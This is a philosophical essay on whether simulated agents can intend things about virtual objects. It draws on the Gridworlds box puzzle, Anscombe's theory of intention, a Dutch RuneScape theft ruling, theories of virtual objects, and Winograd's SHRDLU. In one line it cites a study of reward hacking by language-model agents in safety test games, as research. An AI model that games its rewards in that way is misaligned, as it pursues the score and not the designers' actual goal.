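# Can an artificial agent in a simulated environment intend something about the objects it acts on?

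## The question and the terms it needs

In computer science, an agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that receives information about its environment and selects actions that change it. Researchers often train and test agents inside other programs, such as games, physics simulators and mock offices. They describe the results in terms of purpose, saying that an agent wants the coin, is trying to stack the blocks or meant to break into the server. Whether such descriptions can be literally true depends partly on the agent and partly on the objects, which may exist only in a computer's memory.

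A simple case is a box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test games for learning agents. The agent moves about a grid towards a goal tile, and a box stands in its way. When the agent moves onto the box's tile, the box slides one tile in the same direction if the next tile is empty; otherwise the move fails. The shortest path to the goal pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a slightly longer path that pushes the box to the right, from where the agent can still push it back. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses, the short path scores 45 points and the longer one 43. The designers also keep a second score, which the agent never receives, on which the short path gets only 35 because the box ends up in the corner.

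Suppose an agent takes the short path, and someone watching says that it intends to push the box. That person is claiming that something in the agent concerns the box, or aims at it, and that the agent moves as it does because of that aim. A program that replays a fixed list of moves would push the box just as well, with nothing in it that concerns the box. Another program might keep a perfect record of where the box is but choose its moves by a method that never uses the record, so the first claim can be true without the second.

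### Being about something and being set on something

Philosophers call the property in the first claim intentionality. A state has intentionality when it is about something or represents something, as a belief about the moon or a fear of wasps does. The thing it is about is its intentional object. The word "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets.

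Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, wrote in 1911 that whoever thinks must exist, but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". A reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived, whereas Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists. So whether the box in the puzzle exists does not settle whether the agent has a state that is about it. The agent might aim at a fictional box, as a child can look for a unicorn, or it might have no state about the box even if the box is real.

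Most analytic philosophers deny that there are objects that do not exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a substantial minority accept them. Elizabeth Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, thought the dispute was confused. The direct object in the sentence "John sent Mary a book" is a book, even if someone made the sentence up, and nobody asks which book it was or what sort of existence it has. She thought intentional objects work the same way. When we name one, we say what somebody is thinking of or aiming at, without adding an item to the world.

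An intention is a state with intentionality, specifically the state of being set on doing something or bringing it about. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduced the subject under three heads: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention in acting. Intending differs from wanting. A person may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, but they won't go to the dentist until they intend to. Intending also differs from predicting, since a chess player may be certain of losing without intending to lose. Anscombe held that an intuitive sense of the difference between a prediction and an expression of intention cannot serve as the foundation for a theory.

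An action is also intentional only under some descriptions. In Donald Davidson's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. These describe a single action, which was intentional as turning on the light but not as alerting the burglar. The agent on the short path likewise steps down, pushes the box and traps it in a corner. Its score included no penalty for trapping the box, so there is little reason to say it intended to trap it, if it intended anything.

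Foresight complicates this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires to poison them. By the same reasoning, an agent that could predict what would happen to the box might trap it intentionally without aiming for the corner.

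### The object of an intention and the thing affected

In an example of Anscombe's, a man aims at what he takes to be a stag and shoots his father. The stag is the intentional object of his aim, and his father is the material object because the dark patch he was aiming at against the foliage was his father's hat with his father's head in it. If he had hallucinated the whole scene and hit his father by accident, his aim would have had no material object.

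Anscombe's "material object" need not be made of matter. Her example is a debt of five dollars. A thought about the debt has the debt as its material object, provided that somebody really owes the money. A box in a computer game could therefore be a material object too. Physically, pushing the box changes the electrical state of some memory cells, but the agent's observations contain nothing about memory cells. Calling them the object of its intention would be as strange as saying that somebody writing a letter on a laptop intends to rearrange charges in a chip. But the physics does not settle whether there is also a box, in the way that there is a debt.

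### Steps, policies and rewards

A simulated environment is a program that computes what an agent observes and what its actions cause, usually to imitate some other setting. Here, "observe" means to receive data and "act" means to output one of the permitted moves, so using these words leaves open whether the agent has a mind.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that gives such programs the same two commands. "Reset" puts the environment into a starting state and returns an observation of it. "Step" takes an action *a* and computes the next state *s′* from the current state *s* using a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*), which may involve chance. It then returns a new observation, which depends on *s′*, and a reward, which is a number *r* = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). In the box puzzle, the push rule is part of *T*. Only "step" moves the simulation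 forward, so the box and everything around it stay still if no action arrives.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has received into an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Many agents also carry an internal state from one step to the next. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy π uses this state, *z*, to select the action, *a* = π(*z*), and the agent updates *z* after each action and each new observation. If anything in the agent is about the box, we should look for it in *z* and the workings of π.

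Training is when a procedure runs the policy through many steps, collects the rewards and adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Deployment is when people use the resulting policy for its purpose, normally without further adjustment and often without any reward signal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation for goals. A reward of 7 gets its meaning from the preferences among policies that the whole system of rewards expresses, and means nothing by itself. The notation also cannot express every goal. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that for any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no reward function can express if it depends only on the most recent state. When a designer does find the right numbers, those numbers express the designer's goal. Finding out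 whether the trained network has come to represent the same goal takes evidence about the network.

Details of the set-up can also shape an agent's behaviour. Towers and colleagues imagine a racing game. If the run ends for good at the finish line, the agent loses nothing by crashing just beyond it. If a time limit cuts the run off, and the training procedure estimates the rewards that would have followed, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on.

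Some policies start with prior training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts language models, which are networks first trained to predict text, into the same collection of games, including the box puzzle. Such a model has already learned from a great deal of writing about boxes, while a policy trained only on the grid has learned only from tiles. What is true of one agent's relation to the box may well be false of the other's.

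### Simulations and plain software

Some environments simulate something else. Gymnasium includes eleven that compute the physics of moving robots, and an engineer can check whether a simulated robot arm moves as a metal one would. Other environments consist of software and don't simulate anything. Thyrix's *Why simulated embodied agents?*, which introduces a simple simulator, contrasts a simulated physical environment with "a genuinely computational one, such as the internet or an operating system".

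*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes an early agent of the second sort. This "softbot", or software robot, acted through mail, file transfer and file-handling commands instead of arms. When such a program deletes a file, it actually deletes the file rather than imitating some more genuine deletion. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, therefore counted software settings such as the UNIX operating system as real-world domains.

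The box puzzle fits neither description well. Its boxes and walls are modeled on physical ones, but there is no actual warehouse against which to judge its push rule accurate or inaccurate. A setting can also mix real and invented things. For example, a safety test may give an agent a working file system for an invented company, so that the files are real but the employees on the payroll don't exist.

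### Four questions

Someone who says that an agent intends something about a virtual object has to answer four questions, the first of which is what the agent is acting on. Virtual digitalists hold that the box is a data structure that really exists and has effects, while virtual fictionalists hold that it is an item in a fiction that the computer supports. It takes less argument to establish what a file is.

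*What in the agent is about the object?* According to O'Brien's *Intentional agency* (2019), an agent is intentional only if states about things beyond themselves help to generate and guide its behaviour. A variable that a programmer has named "box position" is about the box only in a derived sense, because, like a road sign, it gets its meaning from the people who use it. Brentano held that only mental states have intentionality, or aboutness. If he was right, and networks have no minds, then the agent could have derived aboutness at most. Many later philosophers reject his restriction and look for conditions that a purely physical system could meet.

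*Does that state produce the behaviour in the right way?* The phrase "in the right way" is needed because a desire and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen, but he does not let go intentionally. One common solution requires the state to keep guiding the movement as it unfolds. A climber who was letting go on purpose would adjust his hands if the rope stuck to them. Researchers can look for something comparable in a network by altering the internal state that tracks the box and checking whether the moves change accordingly.

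*Does the directedness survive a change of environment?* As Abel and Ho explain, psychologists distinguish goals from habits by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, psychologists take this as evidence that it has a goal. One could similarly test the agent by starting the box in a different column, or by connecting the policy to a robot that faces a wooden box. If the agent fails, it may no longer be able to do the task, or it may still act competently but pursue something other than the box.

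Philosophers set different standards for answering this question. For Davidson, an action is intentional when a desire and a belief that make sense of it also cause it. Michael Bratman focuses on intentions, which he treats as commitments that settle what to do and control conduct in a way that desires do not. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe holds that an action is intentional when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it, which requires the agent to know what it is doing without having to observe it. Daniel Dennett regards talk of beliefs and desires as a stance that people adopt because it predicts a system's behaviour. Teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, deal with aboutness more than action. On these theories, what a state represents depends on the function for which evolution or learning selected it.

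Philosophers disagree about how much to demand of a simple agent. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, holds that philosophers have taken human intentional action as their model, and that this makes more elementary agency hard to describe. O'Brien tries to define agency more broadly. Her conditions plausibly admit a cat that stops stalking a pigeon when it notices a dog, even if the cat never weighs a reason. She is less sure about a computer whose designer gives it a desire-like state that, when certain information comes in, has an 80% chance of becoming inactive and a 20% chance of driving the machine's behaviour. The designer no longer directly determines what the machine does, but O'Brien doubts that the computer itself, rather than some process inside it, is in control. She adds that critics make much the same objection to causal theories of human action, which describe one event causing another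 and seem to leave out the agent.

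## A stolen amulet in RuneScape and what virtual objects are

It is doubtful whether a program in a grid world intends anything, but teenagers playing a computer game clearly do. A Dutch criminal case about two such teenagers therefore lets us ask what their intentions were about without first having to establish that they had any. The case concerned an amulet and a mask in RuneScape, an online game in which players hunt for treasure in a medieval world.

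On 6 September 2007, two RuneScape players cycled up to a 13-year-old boy who also played the game as he was on his way home, and demanded money and items from his account. When he refused, they made him come to the house of one of them, where they hit and kicked his head and chest, put him in a chokehold and threatened him with knives. He then opened his account, and they moved an amulet and a mask to one of theirs. This account comes from Dommering (2013), *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*, a Dutch law journal article on the case, which takes the facts from the advocate-general, who advises the Supreme Court. According to Fox News (2015), the Leeuwarden District Court convicted both attackers of theft and gave their ages as 15 and 14.

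The beating was a crime regardless of what a virtual amulet is, but theft under article 310 of the Dutch Criminal Code requires taking away a "good". The defence lawyer argued that the amulet and mask were "neither tangible nor material" and, unlike electricity, had no economic value, the Associated Press reported in *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012).

### Why the court called it theft

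The lawyer mentioned electricity because of a 1921 ruling. Somebody had been switching off an electricity meter at intervals, and the Supreme Court held that this counted as taking a good, since people can control electricity. Dommering recounts that the court later accepted money in a bank account as a good, because of money's function in society, but not a PIN code, which it regarded as a combination of digits in a person's mind. In 1996 it also ruled that computer data was not a good, in the case of an employee who had taken home diskettes of his employer's data and copied them. The judges reasoned that whoever has actual control of a good must lose that control when somebody else gains it, and copying data does not take it away from the first holder.

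The amulet passes that test. When the Supreme Court upheld one youth's conviction in January 2012, it relied on the finding that the victim had actual and exclusive control of the items within the game and lost it through the attackers' actions. It also relied on findings that the items had real value for all three boys and that players acquire such things by putting in time and effort. The judges rejected the objection that the items were merely data, because an object can have properties of data and still be a good. They added that much depends, in borderline cases, on the circumstances and on how the trial judge weighs them. The youth got 144 hours of community service, according to Claims Journal (2012).

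Lawyers and game designers have found the reasoning odd. Arno Lodder points out in *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* (2013) that the game's producer, Jagex, still owns every item, so the owner lost nothing. He adds that RuneScape's rules do not allow players to steal items and that its design is meant to make illegal transfers impossible. In *Text of the ruling in the Dutch VW property case*, the game designer Raph Koster had already called the District Court's treatment of possession shallow.

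Dommering's deeper objection is that game items are strategic positions, which get their value from the rules of the game. Outside a game of chess, he writes, the pieces are blocks of wood without meaning, and Monopoly money stays play money however much of it you win. He sees the sale of RuneScape items on eBay as a by-product of their value in the game, which does not turn them into property. He would have convicted the attackers of extortion and threats instead.

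His own account of ordinary theft weakens this objection. He says that a pickpocket who takes a banknote steals a note with a status that a central bank has given it, not paper or printed digits. If a thief can take a status, the boys may have taken something even though the amulet owes its importance to rules. This leaves open the legal question of whether that importance extends far enough beyond the game for the criminal law to protect it. The court did not need to answer the separate question of what the amulet is.

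### The amulet as a digital object

The most direct answer is virtual digitalism, the view that virtual objects are digital objects, which the philosopher David Chalmers defends in *The Virtual and the Real* (2018). The simplest digital object is a bit, typically a transistor at a high or low voltage. A data structure is an array of bits, such as a record of an item's type and who holds it. Fraser (2024), in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, grants that data structures exist. They have locations, though scattered ones, and they have effects, since changing their values changes what the computer does. A data structure can also remain the same while moving to different transistors, just as a wave can while moving through different water.

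Chalmers's main argument is that virtual objects are digital objects because they can affect other virtual objects and the people who use them, and only digital objects really have those powers. Suppose that wearing the amulet makes a player's character harder to defeat. The obvious candidate for the cause is the record in the computer. The picture of the amulet can't be the cause, because the fight would go the same way with the screen switched off.

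But someone who thinks there is no amulet will reject the first step. Beisbart (2019) observes in *Virtual Realism* that the argument presupposes that there are virtual objects with causal powers, although Chalmers thinks it has some force even if there only *seem* to be. A parallel argument from perception has the same gap. It assumes that we perceive virtual objects and that what we perceive is what causes our perception. Its further premise is that digital objects are the cause.

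The properties of virtual objects are also puzzling, because an amulet on a screen may look red whereas a data structure has no colour. Beisbart explains Chalmers's answer with a grey virtual cat. The cat's virtual greyness is whatever in the data structure makes the cat look grey to somebody wearing a headset. The amulet would be virtually red in the same sense, so nothing inside the machine would have to be red.

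### The amulet as part of a fiction

Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman reject all this. In *Virtual Reality* (2019) they defend virtual fictionalism, based on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In an example of Walton's that Beisbart retells, children in a wood agree that tree stumps count as bears. If there are thirty stumps, there are thirty bears in the game. The stumps are props, real things that determine what the players are to imagine. There are no bears in the wood, nor any bear-like objects apart from the stumps. In a computer game, the props might be the images on the screen or processes in the hardware. Everyone agrees that these exist, and the fictionalist sees no reason to think that an amulet exists as well.

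Jesper Juul, who studies video games, reaches a similar conclusion in *Virtual Reality* (2019) from how designers build virtual things. He argues that games and virtual reality always implement only selected parts of their source material. A jeweller can scrape some metal off an ordinary amulet and test it, but a virtual amulet has only as much metal as its designers chose to implement, and they usually had no reason to implement any.

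Beisbart's own case against digitalism starts with a girl, Tina, who asks for a cat and receives a headset with a virtual one. Her father works on scientific simulations. Tina tells him that if the cat is a real object, then he deals with real virtual galaxies every day. In simulations of how cosmic structure formed, a program tracks the positions of dark matter particles, and scientists identify some clumps of these particles as galaxies. The digitalist's reasons for calling the cat a real object apply equally to such a clump. It depends on hardware processes and has properties such as mass, and a scientist can look at it on a screen.

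One could reply that a simulated galaxy, unlike a virtual room, does not surround the viewer, or that nobody can interact with it. Beisbart answers that programmers could display the galaxy in a headset without changing the simulation, and that the arguments from causes and perception don't depend on interaction. He finds it implausible that all these galaxies, markets and massless levers exist, and he objects to theories that add entities without explaining more.

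A digitalist could accept the galaxies, since believing in data structures assumes little and computer scientists already do. Beisbart replies with a harder case. One way to estimate the area of a shape is to have a computer pick points at random and count how many land inside it. We could describe this calculation as somebody throwing pebbles at the shape, but usually nobody does. If the virtual pebbles exist even when nobody describes the calculation that way, then we can create virtual objects by telling stories about any calculation we like. If they don't, then their existence depends on how somebody views the program, which Beisbart finds weird.

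Fictionalism has problems too. Fraser doubts that people playing Tetris imagine physical blocks in a physical space. Most of them just see virtual blocks moving. Outdoor games often have a dome over the landscape with a sky painted on the inside, and a player who notices the dome feels that they have found out how things really are. On the fictionalist account, they have only moved from one piece of imagining to another. Fraser also argues that if someone turns off the monitor and speakers while playing, there can still be definite facts about what is happening in the virtual world, and the props fictionalists rely on cannot account for them. This seems right if the props are images, but it is less clear if they are processes in the hardware, which continue when the monitor and speakers are off.

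### One amulet and many records

Even if the amulet depends on data structures, it may not be identical to any of them. When programmers rewrite a game for a different machine, players expect the same sword, even though the data structures are new. In an online game, several computers may each hold a record of the same item at once.

Some philosophers who like Chalmers's realism therefore say that digital objects *constitute* virtual ones, as clay constitutes a statue. The clay and the statue cannot be the same thing, because the clay existed first and would survive being squashed, while the statue would not. Lynne Rudder Baker, whose theory of constitution they adapt, held that when a thing of one kind is in the right circumstances, a thing of another kind comes into existence with powers of its own. A painted piece of metal at a junction, in a country with traffic laws, constitutes a stop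 sign, which can direct drivers to stop in a way that bare metal can't. Likewise, a record on a server would constitute an amulet once it played the right part in a game and people regarded it as one.

Chalmers moves in this direction in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2019), a reply to McDonnell and Wildman, Juul, Beisbart and other critics. He now counts anything that depends wholly on data structures as digital, which allows several computers to support the same object. He also says that many virtual objects depend partly on the minds of the people who use them. This second change is a large concession, because if users help determine what virtual objects there are, a digitalist can no longer dismiss Beisbart's dilemma about the pebbles by pointing to the hardware.

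Fraser gives examples of how much users determine about virtual objects. In Super Mario Bros., the plumber Mario touches a mushroom and becomes taller. Suppose the program does this by replacing one data structure with another. Players still say that Mario grew. If the game's makers had told them that his taller twin brother takes over, they would have counted two plumbers, even though the events in the machine would be exactly the same. Fraser can think of no physical object that survives having all its material replaced at once.

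His most awkward case involves two players whose computers each run a copy of a shooting game. The first player's character shoots the second's, but the network is slow, so on the second player's computer the victim is still alive and shoots back. When the copies synchronize, both characters are dead, but for a moment the second character was dead in one copy and alive in the other. If each copy's record fully determines the character's state, as Fraser takes Chalmers to hold, then a real object had contradictory properties. A fictionalist can accept this, because plenty of stories contain contradictions.

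Fraser concludes that virtual objects are social objects. They depend on the states of computers, but social practices and other factors determine which states count as which object. Peter Ludlow goes further, arguing in *The Social Furniture of Virtual Worlds* (2020) that many virtual objects do not depend on data structures. A gang that forms in a virtual chat room, for example, could continue elsewhere after the servers shut down. This is plausible for a gang because its members are people, but it is hard to see how the RuneScape amulet could exist outside the game.

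### Virtual cats and virtual checkmates

Even if the virtual amulet is a real object, it doesn't follow that it is an amulet. Chalmers calls a kind virtual-inclusive if its virtual instances are genuine instances. Chess games are virtual-inclusive but cats are not, since a virtual cat has no ancestors or cells. Juul reports that Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real one if it has the same organisation as an ordinary calculator, so that it actually calculates. Whether something belongs to a virtual-inclusive kind of this sort depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of.

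The distinction also applies to verbs. To checkmate somebody is to reach a certain position under the rules of chess, so a player who does it on a screen has really done it. A payment in a virtual world can also be real, as long as the people concerned accept what changes hands. RuneScape has an exchange where players trade items for gold coins, and a player who hands over coins there has paid, though the same coins would not buy bread. Grasping, however, requires a hand, or something like one, that closes around a thing, and killing requires a living victim. In Fraser's example, a character died and went on shooting, which shows how little a virtual killing needs to have in common with a real one.

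The Dutch case depended on the meaning of "taking away", which by the court's own standard belongs in the same category as checkmating and paying. Somebody takes a thing away if they gain control of it and the previous holder loses control as a result. They can do this without touching it, but only if the thing can't be freely copied, and RuneScape's program prevents copying. If players could duplicate their amulets, there would be nothing to take away, even if every picture and animation stayed the same.

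A claim about what somebody intends therefore needs a verb that fits the intended act. A player who says "I'm going to kill him" about another character seldom intends to kill anyone, though they do intend something, while a player who says "I'm going to take his amulet" may literally intend to take it.

### Acting through an avatar

An avatar is the figure that a player controls in a virtual world. In *Bodies, Selves* (2008), J. David Velleman asks what people are doing when they act through one, with the online world Second Life as his main example. He finds two important differences between these people and children playing make-believe. Children who pretend that a sofa is a ship can decide that it has sprung a leak, but visitors to a virtual world can't make things true by saying so. They have to go and find out what is behind a door, for example. Children also work out what the ship's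 captain would think or want, as authors do for their characters. People in virtual worlds mostly don't attribute thoughts or desires to their avatars, but act on that world because of what they themselves want in it.

Velleman concludes that players really perform their actions in the game, even though the actions are fictional. When a player has the avatar pick something up, the player literally intends to pick it up, although the picking up happens only in the fiction. On his view, then, a literal intention can be about a fictional object, as the earlier remarks about unicorns and Anna Karenina already allowed.

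*Virtual fictional actions* offers fictionalists a different account, in which users act as characters or actors within the fiction. It is meant to answer the objection that people do one another real harm in virtual worlds, for example by groping another user's avatar, which would be puzzling if it were all make-believe. Velleman's description fits the RuneScape attackers better, because they were not playing the part of thieves. They wanted the amulet before they logged in, and most of what they did to get it happened in a house in the Netherlands.

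### What the boys meant to take

If digitalism is correct, the amulet the thieves wanted was a data structure or depended on one. They need not have thought of it that way, and "getting the amulet" describes what they intended much better than "changing a record at Jagex".

If the thieves had copied the victim's record onto a memory stick, they would not have had what they were after, because the copy would have done nothing for their characters in the game. If Jagex had moved the whole game to new machines that morning, the thieves would have wanted the amulet just as much. They were therefore after whatever played the amulet's role in the game, not a particular set of bits. This counts against simply identifying the amulet with one physical record. Chalmers's later position, the constitution view and Fraser's view can all accommodate it, since each lets the amulet survive a change of hardware.

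Fictionalists need a more complicated account. In Anscombe's terms, the boys' intention had the amulet as its intentional object, but it had no amulet as its material object. The boys changed the props, which here were the states of two accounts. A fictionalist can add that they meant to gain something real, the power over the game that the victim had built up. That power is roughly what Dommering calls a strategic position, and the victim did lose it. So the fictionalist can agree with the court that the victim was worse off afterwards, and even that there was a theft, provided the law counts such positions as things that can be stolen.

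Digitalists and fictionalists can both accept the facts about control and loss, so the conviction is only weak evidence for digitalism. It still counts against the view that an intention about a virtual object must be a pretence or a confusion, since the advocate-general's account leaves little doubt that the two defendants really wanted the amulet.

### When no person is playing

The accounts differ more clearly when no people are involved. A program might, for example, play a game like RuneScape overnight as part of its training, with nobody logged in or watching.

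This does not change a strict digitalist's view. The record of the amulet exists and has effects, so the program has a real object to act on. The only open question is whether anything in the program is about that object.

A fictionalist can say that the amulet is still part of a fiction, because a fiction doesn't lapse whenever people stop imagining it. A stump that the children haven't noticed is still a bear in their game. But a dog that drags the stump away removes a bear from the game without playing it, and the program might likewise act on the amulet without taking part in the fiction. Many programs of this sort also receive numbers instead of pictures, so, as with the switched-off monitor, there may be no images to serve as props. The fictionalist would then have to find the props in the hardware and explain why the fiction depends on the imagining of people who never see the game.

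On the remaining views, the amulet depends partly on what people think and do, and it matters which people. Perhaps it is enough that a designer once wrote the amulet into the game and meant it as one, since a statue outlives its sculptor. This answer helps less with a world generated by a neural network, where no programmer may have specified an amulet. Stevan Harnad argues for a much stronger dependence, in which a purely virtual system has meaning only for the people who interpret it.

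Perhaps programs could take the place of users. If a thousand of them traded amulets, competed for them and kept track of who had which, their practice might do what the players' practice does in RuneScape. But it would do so only if the programs had attitudes towards the amulets, and we are trying to find out whether they do. This circularity is less serious than it looks, because an agent can aim to take an amulet that does not exist, although it can succeed only if the amulet exists.

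## SHRDLU and the question why it moved a block

SHRDLU keeps a list of goals that people can read, which makes it easier to discuss whether the program has aims. Terry Winograd wrote the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for his doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970). A person types commands in English, the program moves toy blocks on a simulated table, and the person can then ask why it moved them.

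### A hand, a table and some blocks

The scene contains a table, a box, a hand and several blocks and pyramids of different sizes and colours. The program draws them on a television screen and exchanges messages with a person at a teletype, a typewriter connected to the computer. There is no physical robot. Winograd was studying language, and in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) he explains that he chose a very small domain so that he could give the program detailed knowledge of it.

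SHRDLU stores the state of the scene as short facts, for example that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 is at location (100, 100, 0). When somebody asks where a block is, the program looks up the answer in these facts. Procedures define what it can do to the blocks. The procedure for clearing the top of an object checks whether anything is standing on it. If so, the program sets a goal of removing that thing and then checks again. Once nothing is left, it records that the object is clear.

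Winograd traces what happens when the program has to grasp B1 while the hand is holding something else, B2. The grasping procedure checks that B1 is a movable object and that the hand does not already hold it. It then finds B2 in the hand, which sets off a series of further goals. When the hand is about to move, the list of unfinished goals looks like this:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GRASP B1 | Take hold of B1 |
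| GET-RID-OF B2 | Free the hand from B2 |
| PUTON B2 TABLE1 | Find room for B2 on the table |
| PUT B2 (453 201 0) | Set B2 down at one particular empty spot |
| MOVEHAND (553 301 100) | Move the hand to where it must be to do that |

The program sets each goal to achieve the one above it. If a goal fails, the program goes back to the last point where it had a choice and tries something else.

The program keeps parts of this record after it has finished and uses them to answer questions. For a "why" question it looks up the goal one step above the action, and for a "how" question it looks up the goals directly below. In the dialogue that Winograd published, a person asks for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. One of the red blocks has a green pyramid on it, which the program moves out of the way. Later the person asks why it picked up the pyramid, and the program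 prints "To get rid of it". When the person keeps asking why, the program answers that it got rid of the pyramid to clean off the red cube, that it cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green one, and that it did that to build the stack. It answers the last "why" with "Because you asked me to".

Winograd comments that the system has "some understanding of its own motives", and in the abstract of his 1971 report on the program he credits it with "a simple model of its own mentality". The dialogue is not good evidence of how well SHRDLU conversed. Winograd later recalled that he had worked through it line by line, and that a question from outside it had only some chance of getting an answer. But the program's goals are what matter here, and they would be in the record even if it could not understand any questions about them.

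### Anscombe's question

SHRDLU's answers closely resemble an example in Anscombe's *Intention*, which counts an action as intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if somebody knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump, since the face explains the accident but was not their reason for knocking the cup off. It also does not apply if the person did not know they were doing it. It does apply if they answer "for no particular reason", so a person can doodle intentionally.

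The example is a fuller version of the first section's man pumping poisoned water. In the passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, the people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews. Whoever poisoned the water hopes that better rulers will replace them, and has told the man at the pump. The man is moving his arm up and down to pump water, pumping to refill the house's supply and, if he has joined the plot, refilling it to poison the people inside. These answers to the question "why?" form Anscombe's series, and each is a further description of the same action. If the questions continue, the answers go beyond what he is doing now, to the good government he hopes for, and give only the intention with which he pumps. He is also wearing out his shoes, but that description is not part of the series.

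Anscombe holds that someone who explains an action by giving its purpose can't also admit that the action won't achieve that purpose. A man pumping poisoned water into a house could keep pumping after learning that the family had switched to bottled water, but he would no longer be doing it in order to poison them.

Anscombe also holds that if somebody is doing something intentionally, she knows that she is doing it, which Özaltun (2016) states as a thesis in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*. Anscombe thinks that she knows it without observation. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* traces this idea to Wittgenstein's remarks on how people know the arrangement of their limbs. A person sitting at a table can know that her legs are crossed without looking, and according to Anscombe she can know that she is writing a letter without watching herself.

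Anscombe calls this knowledge practical. Schwenkler writes in *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’* that knowledge is traditionally conceived as passively reflecting how things are, whereas practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes down butter when the basket contains margarine, his record is wrong. But if the shopper has butter on his own list and buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, not in the list.

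Davidson thought the knowledge requirement too strong. In his example, a man presses hard on his pen, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Defenders of Anscombe can answer that he at least knows he is writing, and that he would not be making copies intentionally unless he knew something like that. The less knowledge intentional action requires, the more likely it is that SHRDLU is capable of it.

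### Where the goal record fits

The order of the goals closely matches Anscombe's order. A planner works from the end down to the means, and the "why" questions go back up the same series, from the hand's movement to the stack. The record also shows which things the program did as a means to something and which merely resulted. Setting down the green pyramid may have brought it nearer to the box, but none of the program's goals concerned that distance, just as none of the pumper's plans concerned his shoes.

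SHRDLU's explanations of its actions are in one respect more reliable than people's. Somebody who explains why he slammed a door may be making up a flattering story, but SHRDLU's answers come from the goals that made the hand move. The reason it gives is therefore one it acted on, if it acted for reasons at all. Few agents could offer clearer evidence that the supposed aim produces the behaviour.

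SHRDLU has more difficulty meeting the condition about means and ends. It does abandon a means that fails, because the failure sends it back to its last choice, but it cannot consider beforehand whether a means will work. When the person in the dialogue asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program prints that it does not know, since there is no example in the scene. When the person then tells it to stack up two pyramids, it tries, fails and prints "I can't". Winograd explains that the system cannot examine its own programs in detail, although they determine what it can do. A person who believes that moving the pyramid will clear the cube can reconsider after hearing an objection. In SHRDLU, the connection between moving the pyramid and clearing the cube is part of the procedure, and Winograd describes no way for a remark typed at the teletype to change it.

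The top of the series looks odd as well, because SHRDLU can give no reason for obeying the command. A person asked why they did as they were told might mention their wages or a wish to be helpful. Anscombe thought that such explanations have to end in something the agent sees as desirable. In her example, we would not understand a man who says he wants a saucer of mud but can't say what would be good about having one. Still, people carry out small requests all day without a further aim in mind, and it would be harsh to deny that they do so intentionally. The difference is that they could have declined, whereas SHRDLU declines to build a stack only when it is unable to.

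### What SHRDLU knows about what it is doing

Near the end of the dialogue, the person asks SHRDLU why it dropped a certain block. SHRDLU never dropped the block, and it replies that it can't explain "a non-existent event". This sounds like one of Anscombe's cases in which the question does not apply, but in her cases something usually did happen. A cup fell, or a man wore out his shoes, and the person asked rejects the question because he was unaware of doing it or did not mean to. SHRDLU rejects the question because its memory contains no such event.

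The comparison fails for practical knowledge. SHRDLU knows what its hand is doing without observation, if it knows this at all, but it also knows where the box is without observation, because it looks up both. Anscombe contrasted the way people know their own actions with the way they know about everything else, and that contrast doesn't apply to SHRDLU because it has nothing to find out by observation.

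The same problem appears when we compare SHRDLU's goals to the shopping list and its stored facts to the detective's record. A cook can mean to put the salt on the shelf and miss, or believe that it is on the shelf when somebody has moved it. Neither happens on SHRDLU's table, because the hand does not slip and nobody else moves the blocks. Winograd notes that the system has complete information about basic properties such as location, so it can correct a person who says that there were five blocks to the left of the box when there were four. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it. SHRDLU's stored facts can hardly be wrong about where B1 is, because in this simulation B1's location is little more than what the program has stored.

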